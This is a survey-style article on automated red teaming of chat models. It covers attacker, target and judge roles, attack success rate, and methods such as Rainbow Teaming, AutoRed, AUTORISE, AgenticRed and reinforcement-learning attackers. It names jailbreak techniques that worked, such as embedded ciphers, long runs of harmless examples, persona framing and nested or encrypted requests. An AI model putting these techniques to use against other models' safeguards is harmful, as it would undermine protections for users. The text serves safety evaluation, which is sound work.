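# Automated generation of adversarial test prompts for chat models

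## What is an automated adversarial test, and when does a chat model fail it?

An automated adversarial test is a test in which a computer program writes an input meant to make a chat model misbehave, sends it to the model and records the response. The program is usually a language model too. Developers run these tests in large numbers before releasing a chat model, and outside testers run them on models already in use. The tests are a form of red teaming, which means probing a system as an adversary would to find its failures before others do. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the military term to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s. In such exercises, a red team plays the adversary and a blue team defends.

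An automated adversarial test involves three roles. The target model is the chat model under test. The attacker model is the language model or other program that writes the test prompts. The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure.

### What safety training adds

A chat model starts as a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Developers then train it on example requests paired with suitable replies, a stage called instruction tuning. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's replies, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer.

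Developers use the later stages of training to limit what a model will do as well as to shape how it responds. A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text. After safety training, it should decline to help plan a fraud, point out when a question rests on a mistake, and treat people of different groups alike. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, mentions a "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and has no safeguards. Safety training changes how a model responds to a request, but may not remove the information behind a harmful answer. Developers therefore add further safeguards. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into classes such as safe and unsafe, and with later searches for misuse.

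None of this is guaranteed, because users can type anything and the examples in safety training cover only part of it. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was open to attacks in languages with little training text, a case its safety training had missed. A benchmark with a fixed list of questions would have found that gap only if it included those languages. Verma and colleagues compare benchmarks to the routine checks that programmers rerun after every software change, and red teaming to hunting for new bugs and writing a check for each.

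### The loop

Most automated systems follow the same steps. A tester chooses a goal, such as finding out whether the target will give false information about how to vote. The attacker model receives the goal, often with a seed (an example, topic or instruction to base new prompts on), and writes an adversarial test prompt. The target replies as it would to any user. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 if the target failed and 0 otherwise. The program stores the result. In many systems it also passes the verdict back to the attacker model, which revises the prompt and tries again.

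*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes this as an algorithm that makes at most K tries. Each try runs the current prompt against a fresh copy of the task. If the judge returns 1, the run stops and keeps the prompt. If the judge returns 0, the target's own session generates a criticism of the failed attempt. The attacker model, in a separate session, then uses that criticism and the history of earlier attempts to write the next prompt. Using the target as critic is specific to this design, but the cycle of attempt, verdict and revision is common in the field. The same cycle also covers attacks placed in a document or web page the target reads, instead of in the user's message.

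Judges range from crude to elaborate. Purpura and colleagues list keyword matching, trained text classifiers, language models, and human readers. A keyword list is easy to control and takes little compute, but it misses anything its author left out.

Testers can reuse stored prompts in later tests. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety measures) from earlier testing periods to make sure the weaknesses it had fixed had not returned. It then ran new rounds of testing with its latest internal attacker models.

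### Attack success rate

The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as a standard metric throughout the literature. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of more than 120 papers, write it as

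ASR = Σᵢ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test prompts, |D| is how many there are, Qᵢ is one of them, and I equals 1 if the target complies with that prompt and 0 if it does not. Suppose an attacker model makes 200 attempts and the judge counts 30 failures. The ASR is 30/200, or 15%.

The "success" in ASR is the tester's, so every successful attack is a failure by the target. A low ASR is a good result for the target, provided the attacks were good. Similarly, the last line of the algorithm with K tries described above returns "failure" exactly when the target has withstood every try. Developers often publish the complement of ASR instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every reply short of a refusal counts as a failure by the target, the ASRs are 8.5% and 41%.

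Lin and colleagues find that published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) differ mainly in the judge, the function I. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define ASR as the fraction of attacks "judged successful", and treat the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the criteria the tester cares about.

Attack success rates (ASRs) for current models can be very low. In a test reported by Anthropic (2026), an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan tried to subvert Claude Fable 5.1 while the model operated a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an ASR of 0.07%. Five attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 (0.18%), a difference that Anthropic does not distinguish from noise.

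A target that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Lin and colleagues call it "overkill" when a model refuses a harmless question that contains an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. Careful testers measure overkill alongside ASR. For example, Anthropic's election test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones.

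### Three kinds of failure

Harmful compliance means that the target does something its rules forbid. To recognise it, a judge needs the rules and enough knowledge of the subject to tell whether the help is usable, since a reply may open with a warning and then comply in full, or sound willing but contain nothing that works. The verdict can also depend on context. Verma and colleagues give the example of encryption code, which a security developer and a criminal hacker might request in the same words. Some violations emerge only over several messages, so Anthropic's election test has a second part, in which another AI model plays a user who keeps trying to get Claude to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of those conversations when the testers reached it directly, without added instructions.

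An uncorrected falsehood is a failure in which the target accepts or builds on a false claim in the prompt. The user need not be hostile and may include the claim by accident. For example, if someone asks why a minister resigned when the minister did not, a target that supplies reasons has failed. The rules are of little help to the judge here, who must know what is true and, for facts that change, what was true on which date. The judge must also distinguish a target that corrects the claim from one that only says it cannot confirm it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in a related test, which asks factual questions on 41 subjects without allowing the model to look anything up, and marks each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, which a count of right answers alone would miss. The questions in that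 test contain no false claims, so it measures how often a model invents facts more than how often it accepts false ones, but the same three marks suit both.

A biased answer treats people or viewpoints unequally without good reason, and a judge can seldom detect this from a single reply. A lukewarm essay for one party's health policy seems unobjectionable until the judge sees that the same target wrote an enthusiastic one for the other party. Anthropic's political test allows this comparison by using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite sides, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness in direct use, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Because such a test scores pairs of answers, its results do not translate directly into an ASR over single prompts.

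A single reply can fail in more than one way. If a prompt asks for a news article built around a false polling date and the target model writes it, a judge given the rulebook will record harmful compliance, and a judge given the facts will record an uncorrected falsehood. A study that uses only one of these judges will miss failures that the other would catch.

### Training cutoff and retrieval

Because the judge needs dated facts, the target's training cutoff also matters. This is the date after which a model's pretraining data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for models from Claude Opus 3 (August 2023) to Claude Fable 5 (January 2026) and warns that answers about later events may be inaccurate. Coverage of the last weeks before a cutoff is also likely to be thin, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.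 Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", though both fall in June 2026 for this model. The model came out on 1 September, at least two months after those cutoffs.

Post-cutoff material consists of documents and claims about events later than the cutoff. A target can still handle such material if someone places it in the input. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an example from the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. In them, Anthropic states that it suspended access to two other Claude models in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It adds that Claude knows of these events from no other source and should not deny the suspension. Anthropic evidently saw some risk that the model would otherwise contradict a user who was right.

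Retrieval does the same job on demand by fetching documents from a collection or the web and placing them in a model's input. Verma and colleagues distinguish information stored in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, from information held in outside systems such as search indexes and databases. In a test, the target may use retrieval to look up an answer, and an attacker model may use it to find documents to base its prompts on.

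Recent material may make a target fail more often. The case is clearest for falsehoods, because a target with no record of an event cannot contradict a false claim about it from memory. Unaided, it can at best say that it does not know. The link is less direct for harmful compliance, since a rule against election lies applies to next month's election as much as to the last one. Still, a request may involve a name or a quarrel that appears nowhere in the safety training, and the target may not recognise what it is being asked to help with. Similarly, a target could give a biased answer about a new controversy if it has seen no balanced treatment of it. But unfamiliar material might just as well make a target more cautious. A judge that is a language model also has a training cutoff, so it may miss the falsehoods that the test is meant to find.

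### The first automated red team

Before 2022, testers mostly wrote hostile prompts by hand or filled in templates. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write them instead. The target was a chatbot that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made from Gopher, its language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the prompts, and a smaller version of it judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers had trained this judge on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots, so its standard for what counts as offensive came from human work.

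The team generated questions in four ways. In zero-shot generation, the attacker model continued a prompt that contained only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the numeral 1. Few-shot generation added five of the resulting questions to the prompt as examples, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. Supervised learning trained the attacker model further on the questions that had drawn such replies. Reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker model for each offensive reply it provoked.

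The zero-shot method produced half a million distinct questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) led to failures, meaning replies that the judge marked as offensive. Most of the questions were mild, and the chatbot gave insulting replies even to some about its pet peeves. Only 2.3% of the zero-shot questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that human adversaries had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

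Few-shot generation raised the failure rate with hardly any loss of diversity, meaning how much the generated prompts differ in topic, wording or method. Supervised learning reached a similar rate with less diversity. At the most aggressive reinforcement learning setting, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model had learned to keep asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

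In answering the same half-million questions, the chatbot also gave 1,709 replies that reproduced at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In a separate test of bias, the attacker model generated names of groups and questions with a blank for the name, and the researchers compared how often the replies about each group were offensive. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that the method's weak point is the judge, which, if flawed, raises false alarms and, worse, misses whole types of failure. They offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

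Later the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's work with human attackers. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By their own account, the workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

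That figure is nearly ten times the 3.7%, but the two are not directly comparable. The crowdworkers had several turns and got two replies at each, they faced different models, and they rated their own work. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among them and the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Judging whether some replies were dangerous, such as instructions for making a bomb, required specialist knowledge, and the researchers did not know which workers had it.

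The human attacks did show differences between safety methods. Ganguli and colleagues tested four types of model at three sizes. Based on scores from an automatic harmlessness rater, models with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The hardest to attack was a system that generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. All these models and the Gopher chatbot are long out of use, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

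The human-written attacks also lacked diversity. Roughly 50 workers wrote about 80% of them, and some workers reused a single template, changing only a word or two each time, to finish tasks faster. Perez's attacker model repeated itself because repetition drew offensive replies. In both cases, the number of attacks grew faster than the range of failures they could reveal. Anthropic's staff found through informal testing that the RLHF model would turn offensive if asked to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the dataset they released.

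## How do prompted models and search algorithms write test prompts?

The simplest way to get test prompts is to ask a language model for them, as Perez and colleagues did in 2022. Many later methods also use a language model without training it further. Testers instead change things such as its instructions, the earlier prompts it sees, or the rule for keeping and discarding what it writes. In some recent systems, another model writes the program that runs the attack. Most of these methods work with ordinary paid access to the target model. The main difficulty is getting varied prompts, because a language model given the same instruction thousands of times tends to produce the same few.

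### The task as a constrained search

A tester wants prompts that make the target fail, differ from one another and cover every kind of failure that matters, all within a budget. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write this as a single mathematical problem. Let M be the target model, A a set of test prompts p₁, p₂ and so on, and k the number of failure categories. A detector Vⱼ reads a prompt and the target's reply and returns a score from 0 to 1 for category j, and wⱼ is the importance of that category. The search looks for the set A with the largest value of

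Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ · Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ))

subject to

|A| ≤ Nₘₐₓ, D(A) ≥ δ and C(A) ≥ γ.

The first condition caps the number of prompts. D(A) is the diversity of the set, which must reach at least δ. A common way to measure diversity is to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and to average the distance between all pairs. C(A) is coverage, the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold τⱼ:

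C(A) = (1/k) Σⱼ I(max over p in A of Vⱼ(p, M(p)) > τⱼ)

I is 1 or 0, as in the formula for ASR. Wei and colleagues used six categories and set γ to 0.8. Failures in four categories give a coverage of 0.67, which is too low, while failures in five give 0.83.

The conditions matter because the sum alone rewards repetition. With equal weights, ten near-copies of a prompt that scores 0.9 have a higher total score than ten prompts that score 0.6 each and expose different weaknesses. Nₘₐₓ limits only the prompts in the set, so a generator may try many more than it keeps. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a method that trains its attacker model, instead limits how many times the tester may query the target. This limit is stricter because it includes discarded attempts.

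Wei and colleagues tested the conditions by removing them one at a time in attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. With all three conditions, their system found 47 distinct vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the diversity condition, measured diversity fell from 0.81 to 0.42, and the system found 39 vulnerabilities in four categories. Without the coverage condition, it found 44, but in only two categories. Removing the size limit raised the total to 52 but cut the yield from 4.7 vulnerabilities per hundred prompts to 1.1. These figures come from one target, and some categories, such as deceptive alignment (in which a model conceals its real aims), are hard to judge from a reply. The coverage result is still a useful warning that a tester who looks only at the total could easily miss the loss of four categories.

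### Structured prompting

Developers can plan for variety before the attacker model writes anything. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single instruction with a recipe, in which developers choose the dimensions that matter for their product and a language model fills each one with examples. The demonstration used harmful activities (such as insurance fraud), text formats (such as a Wikipedia article) and regions of the world. Developers then edit the lists and decide how many prompts each entry should get. For each activity, the program draws formats and regions at random and asks the model for prompts that combine all three. Every prompt keeps the labels of its combination, so developers can see which combinations are missing.

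The demonstration produced 3,269 prompts for an imaginary writing product with users around the world. About 41% of them contained a region from a keyword list, compared with none of the prompts from an adapted version of Perez's method. For harmful activities, the shares were 38% and 21%. The recipe explicitly included both topics, so its advantage is not very surprising. The comparison also measured what the prompts mention rather than how often a target failed on them. The lists did not guarantee an even spread, since five regions accounted for 53% of all the region keywords. Because a model writes the lists, an event newer than its training data appears only if a developer adds it.

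In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) give the attacker model different personas, which are short descriptions of people such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and ask it to write a harmful request from each person's point of view. The personas come from an open collection that language models generated from web text. The researchers chose Mistral Large 2 as the attacker because they wanted a model that follows instructions well but has relatively weak safety training, so that it would seldom refuse.

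AutoRed uses no seed prompts. Many other generators start from a published list of harmful requests and rewrite each one or wrap it in a misleading context. Diao and colleagues argue that the resulting prompts stay close in meaning to the originals, however much the wording changes, and so keep testing the same weaknesses. Published lists can also end up in the training data of newer models, which makes them less useful as tests.

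In the first of two stages, the attacker model writes a small batch of prompts, and the program sends each one to six small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. A prompt's score, from 0 to 6, is the number of models that give a reply the judge considers unsafe. The researchers then train a separate model, the verifier, to predict this score from the prompt alone. In the second stage, the attacker writes prompts in bulk and the verifier scores them without querying any target model. Prompts that score 6 form a "Hard" set of 820, and those that score 5 form a "Medium" set of 6,342. Weak prompts go back to the attacker for revision.

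Diao and colleagues then tried both sets on eight larger models, all from 2024, so the results are dated. The table gives the ASR in percent for five of these models, along with results for three generators that start from existing material. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in another task, CodeChameleon encrypts the request, and GPTFuzzer alters human-written jailbreak templates.

| Target | AutoRed Hard | AutoRed Medium | ReNeLLM | CodeChameleon | GPTFuzzer |
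|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 29.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 Chat | 83.8 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 69.4 | 41.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 64.0 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 50.0 |

AutoRed's advantage is consistency. CodeChameleon beats it on the DeepSeek model but fails almost completely on the Llama model. Four sets of human-written prompts stayed below 8% on every model. However, part of the gap comes from selection, because the Hard set contains only prompts that the verifier predicted would defeat all six small models, while the human-written sets were not filtered this way. Revision is also inefficient. When Mistral Large 2 revised 50,000 prompts with a score of 0, only 618 (about 1.2%) reached 5 or 6 in the first round.

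When Diao and colleagues asked the larger models only whether a prompt was harmful, GPT-4o flagged 70% of the Hard set and DeepSeek's model flagged 8%. The researchers conclude that professional wording hides the harmful intent well. But some of the prompts may be legitimate professional questions, in which case the judge counted some legitimate answers as failures. People who know pharmacy or construction would need to review the prompts to settle this.

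### Quality-diversity search

Evolutionary methods build new prompts out of successful ones, whereas AutoRed revises its failures. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm ends up with many variants of the single best solution. A quality-diversity algorithm instead looks for the best solution of each of many types. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to test prompts. Its program keeps a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells.

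In each round, the program picks a random prompt from the grid as the parent and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. An attacker model rewrites the parent, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its style. If the result is too similar to the parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target replies to it, and a judge compares this reply with the target's reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. The new prompt replaces the existing one only if the judge finds the new reply more unsafe.

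For example, a grid with two risk categories and two styles has four cells, which start with prompts a, b, c and d. In round 1, the program picks a as the parent and d's cell as the destination. The attacker rewrites a into a new prompt, e. The judge prefers e to d, so e replaces d, and a stays in its cell. In round 2, the program picks e as the parent and b's cell as the destination. The attacker rewrites e into f, but the judge prefers b, so the program discards f.

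| Cell | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1, style 1 | a | a | a |
| Risk 1, style 2 | b | b | b |
| Risk 2, style 1 | c | c | c |
| Risk 2, style 2 | d | e | e |

A new prompt competes only with the prompt already in its cell. Even if f worked better than c, it could not replace c, so a strong prompt about one risk never replaces a weaker prompt about another. But a successful prompt in one cell can be the starting point for a successful prompt in another, as a was for e. The ASR was lower when Samvelyan and colleagues made the program write each prompt from scratch, or derive it only from earlier prompts in the same cell.

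After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 prompts left in the grid to be successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. This figure covers only the prompts that survived, whereas Perez's 3.7% covered everything the attacker wrote. The choice of judge also mattered a lot. In a test on 100 specified harmful behaviours, one classifier counted 66 successes covering 41 behaviours, and another counted 8 successes covering 7. Under both classifiers, Rainbow Teaming still beat PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model keeps revising a prompt for one goal.

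The judge inside the search compares two replies instead of scoring each one, partly because a score has a maximum. Once a prompt reaches that maximum, the program cannot recognise a better one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Its judge looked for refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and more for compliance. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, so the search had no better prompts to build on and stopped improving. The run filled only 36 of the 216 cells in its grid. A judge that compared replies in pairs might still have ranked the ambiguous ones.

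The same search can look for false answers if it uses a different judge. Samvelyan and colleagues built a grid of trivia questions, sorted by topic, question word and length, and searched for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answered wrongly. A larger Llama model supplied the reference answers, so the search would miss any mistake both models made. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the grid to agents, which are models that use software tools. Its judge reads the whole sequence of actions to decide whether it caused the harm, since an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable.

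### Searching over attack programs

Rainbow Teaming fixes the styles and the procedure in advance, and only the prompts evolve. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets the procedure change as well. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits one Python file that contains the whole attack strategy: the prompt templates, the mix of techniques, and the rules for matching techniques to targets. A separate program, the harness, runs the strategy for five minutes and scores it. The agent can read the detailed results but cannot change the harness. The edit stays if the score rises; otherwise the program restores the previous version. Either way, the agent records the edit and its result in a notebook for later cycles.

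The score is

S = 0.60·r + 0.10·d + 0.10·n + 0.10·c + 0.10·t

where r is the ASR and d is the average distance between the prompts' embeddings. The novelty term, n, is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the last three cycles. The last two terms measure coverage: c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t is the share of targets with at least one.

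Three language models from different companies act as judges, and an attack counts as successful if at least two of them classify it that way. Their first set of instructions, borrowed from a published benchmark, counted replies that merely discussed a harmful topic as successful attacks. When Gautam and colleagues compared the verdicts with 1,100 human labels, only 66.5% of the attacks judged successful had actually succeeded. Instructions that asked whether the reply would actually enable harm raised this to 91.3%. In a system like this, a lenient judge inflates the final success rate, and the agent would also spend the whole run learning to satisfy that judge.

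To test whether editing code helps, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. Over the last 13 cycles, the version that could adjust only numerical settings averaged an ASR of 46%. The version that could also add techniques as written templates averaged 64%, and the one with full control of the code averaged 79%. The second version resembles earlier systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer, which build up a library of strategies described in words.

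The main comparison used AutoRISE-Standard, a set of 200 prompts that the agent had developed against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3. Gautam and colleagues sent these prompts to five models that were not used in development. The average ASR was 40.0%, 17.0 points above the strongest baseline, a published set of prompts called JBDistill-Bench, but ASR differed widely between models.

| Held-out target | AutoRISE-Standard (%) | JBDistill-Bench (%) | Difference (points) |
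|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 37.0 | +51.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0 | 41.6 | +23.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0 | 10.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 23.0 | +17.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini accounts for 60% of the total gain, and it is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, one of the models the agent had practised on. Without it, the average advantage is 8.5 points. The baselines were also fixed lists of prompts not adapted to these targets, so the result does not show that AutoRISE would beat another adaptive attacker with the same budget.

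A second run used two harder practice targets, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, for 150 cycles. The resulting prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best baselines. Only about 29% of the successful prompts for GPT-5.4 worked again when the researchers repeated them. The two runs together cost $116, mostly for the judges, and took about 15 hours.

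*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) evolves complete red-teaming systems. A "meta agent", OpenAI's GPT-5, reads an archive of existing systems and their attack success rates, then writes the code for new ones. The archive starts with two designs by human researchers. In each of ten generations, the meta agent writes three candidates, and the program tests each on 16 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The program then tests the best candidate on 50 requests and adds it to the archive. The systems also share a memory of earlier prompts to avoid repeating known failures.

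Yuan and colleagues developed systems against three small open-weight models and reached attack success rates of 96% on Llama 2 7B, 98% on Llama 3 8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. Adversarial Reasoning, a strong earlier method, reached 60%, 88% and 80% on the same models. When the researchers removed the better of the two human-made starting designs, the search stopped improving after the second generation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the meta agent, it never matched the original results.

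The best systems also worked on larger commercial models, but the number of queries they needed varied widely. The system developed on Llama 2 7B succeeded on every request against GPT-5.1, using 94 queries per success. It succeeded on 88% of requests against GPT-5.2, using 221 queries per success, and on 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, using 736. The system developed on Qwen3-8B had a similar ASR on Haiku 4.5 (44%) but used 53 queries per success. These ASRs count a request as a success if any one of many attempts works, so a target can refuse nearly every attempt and still have an ASR of 100%. The ASRs also depend on a judge that the systems can consult during the attack. In a check against five human readers, this judge agreed with the majority on 88.5% of replies, but it counted as successes a quarter of the attacks that the readers considered failures.

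### Does optimising for success narrow the prompts?

All of these methods except AART select prompts or programs by how often they succeed, which is likely to narrow the results, as it did in Perez's reinforcement learning. Rainbow Teaming shows the same effect without any training. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the filter that discards near-copies of the parent prompt, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became far more repetitive. Their self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at the ASR would have chosen the repetitive prompts, even though they make a worse test. For this reason, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

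AutoRed uses personas as an outside source of variety. The average distance between prompts in its Hard set was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for ReNeLLM and 0.29 for CodeChameleon. The filter then removes some of this variety, and 55% of the personas behind the most successful prompts worked in healthcare, construction or manufacturing.

Rainbow Teaming uses a grid to keep its test prompts varied. Of all the approaches to variety, this is the easiest to check, because weak or empty cells are easy to see. But the grid covers only the differences its designers thought of, so it has no row for a risk they left out.

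AutoRISE's score, S, rewards variety only slightly. A rise of 10 percentage points in the attack success rate (ASR) adds 0.06 to S, as much as a rise of 0.6 in the diversity term, which is a very large change on that scale. Three of the techniques the agent started with produced 90% of the successes in the first run, and two techniques produced 97% in the second.

AgenticRed can replace the ASR with a measure of novelty when it chooses between systems. A system then scores well if its successful prompts are far from those already in memory, and the prompts did become more varied over the generations under this rule. The high ASRs come from runs that selected for success, so they do not show that one run can produce both high ASRs and varied prompts. The system designs converged in the runs against Llama 2 7B, where all ten generations used attack templates and combined and altered earlier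 prompts. Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the meta agent having learned from the same published research.

Shelar and Desell (2026) tested such protections directly in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their program sorted prompts into "species" by similarity as the search went on, instead of using a grid fixed beforehand. They compared two ways of measuring similarity and two ways of forming groups, running each combination ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. The diversity of the top-scoring prompts fell in all four combinations, and preserving more species did not reliably keep those prompts more varied.

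Most of these measures compare the text of the prompts, which is only a rough guide to how many weaknesses a test has found. Two prompts on unrelated subjects can succeed for the same reason. The prompts from AutoRISE's second run span eight categories of harm, yet nearly all of them rely on a cipher explained in the prompt or on a long series of harmless examples before the real request. A developer who blocked those two techniques could bring the ASR on that set close to zero without fixing any other weakness.

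## How is a model trained to write test prompts?

Training changes the attacker model's weights so that it writes effective prompts more readily, whereas prompting and search leave the model unchanged. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Perez and colleagues used it in 2022, but their attacker ended up writing nearly the same question repeatedly. Most later work aims for the higher attack success rate (ASR) that reinforcement learning can bring, without that loss of diversity.

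### One round of training

Training adds a step to the usual loop of prompt, reply and verdict. The program turns the judge's score into a reward, then adjusts the attacker's weights so that prompts with above-average rewards become more likely. If the judge writes its verdict in prose, the program also needs a rule for extracting a number from it. *RedRFT* (2025), a framework for comparing such training methods, includes a rule of this kind.

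The size of the adjustment depends on how a prompt compares with others. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a system that Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses to test the filters around a financial-services model. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. Each attack receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and the program calculates its advantage:

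A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ is the mean reward of the 12 attacks on the same goal, and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attack gets a reward of 1 and the other eleven get 0, the successful attack has an advantage of 2.44 and the others each have −0.22.

If all 12 attacks score 0, every advantage is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. An untrained attacker therefore can't learn from a target that refuses everything. For this reason, Liu and colleagues use graded scores, so that a partly cooperative reply scores higher than a flat refusal.

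### Why the attacker repeats itself

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty to the usual objective. Their attacker learns to maximise

E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z)) + Σᵢ λᵢ Bᵢ(x) − λ_E log π(x|z) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the instruction to the attacker, x is the prompt it writes, and y is the target's reply.
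- π is the attacker, and π(x|z) is the probability that it writes x when given z. E is the average over many such trials.
- R(y) is the failure reward, meaning the judge's score for the reply.
- π_ref is a reference model, usually the attacker as it was before training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's choice of text has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty.
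- Bᵢ(x) is a novelty reward, which is higher when x differs more from earlier prompts. There can be several, each with its own weight λᵢ.
- The last term is an entropy bonus with weight λ_E. It pays more for prompts the attacker seldom writes, which keeps its output random.

The divergence penalty keeps the prompts close to natural language. Without it, the attacker could learn to write gibberish that scores well. If training makes a prompt 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty for that prompt is about 4.6β, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

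A small example shows what happens when the objective contains only R(y). Suppose the attacker can write three prompts, each exposing a different weakness. Prompt A makes the target fail 60% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. The attacker starts by writing each one equally often. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round multiplies each prompt's probability by its failure rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

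| Rounds | A | B | C | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 58% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 60% |

The average reward is highest when the attacker writes only A, even though B is nearly as good. The attack success rate (ASR) rises by ten percentage points, but two of the three weaknesses are no longer tested.

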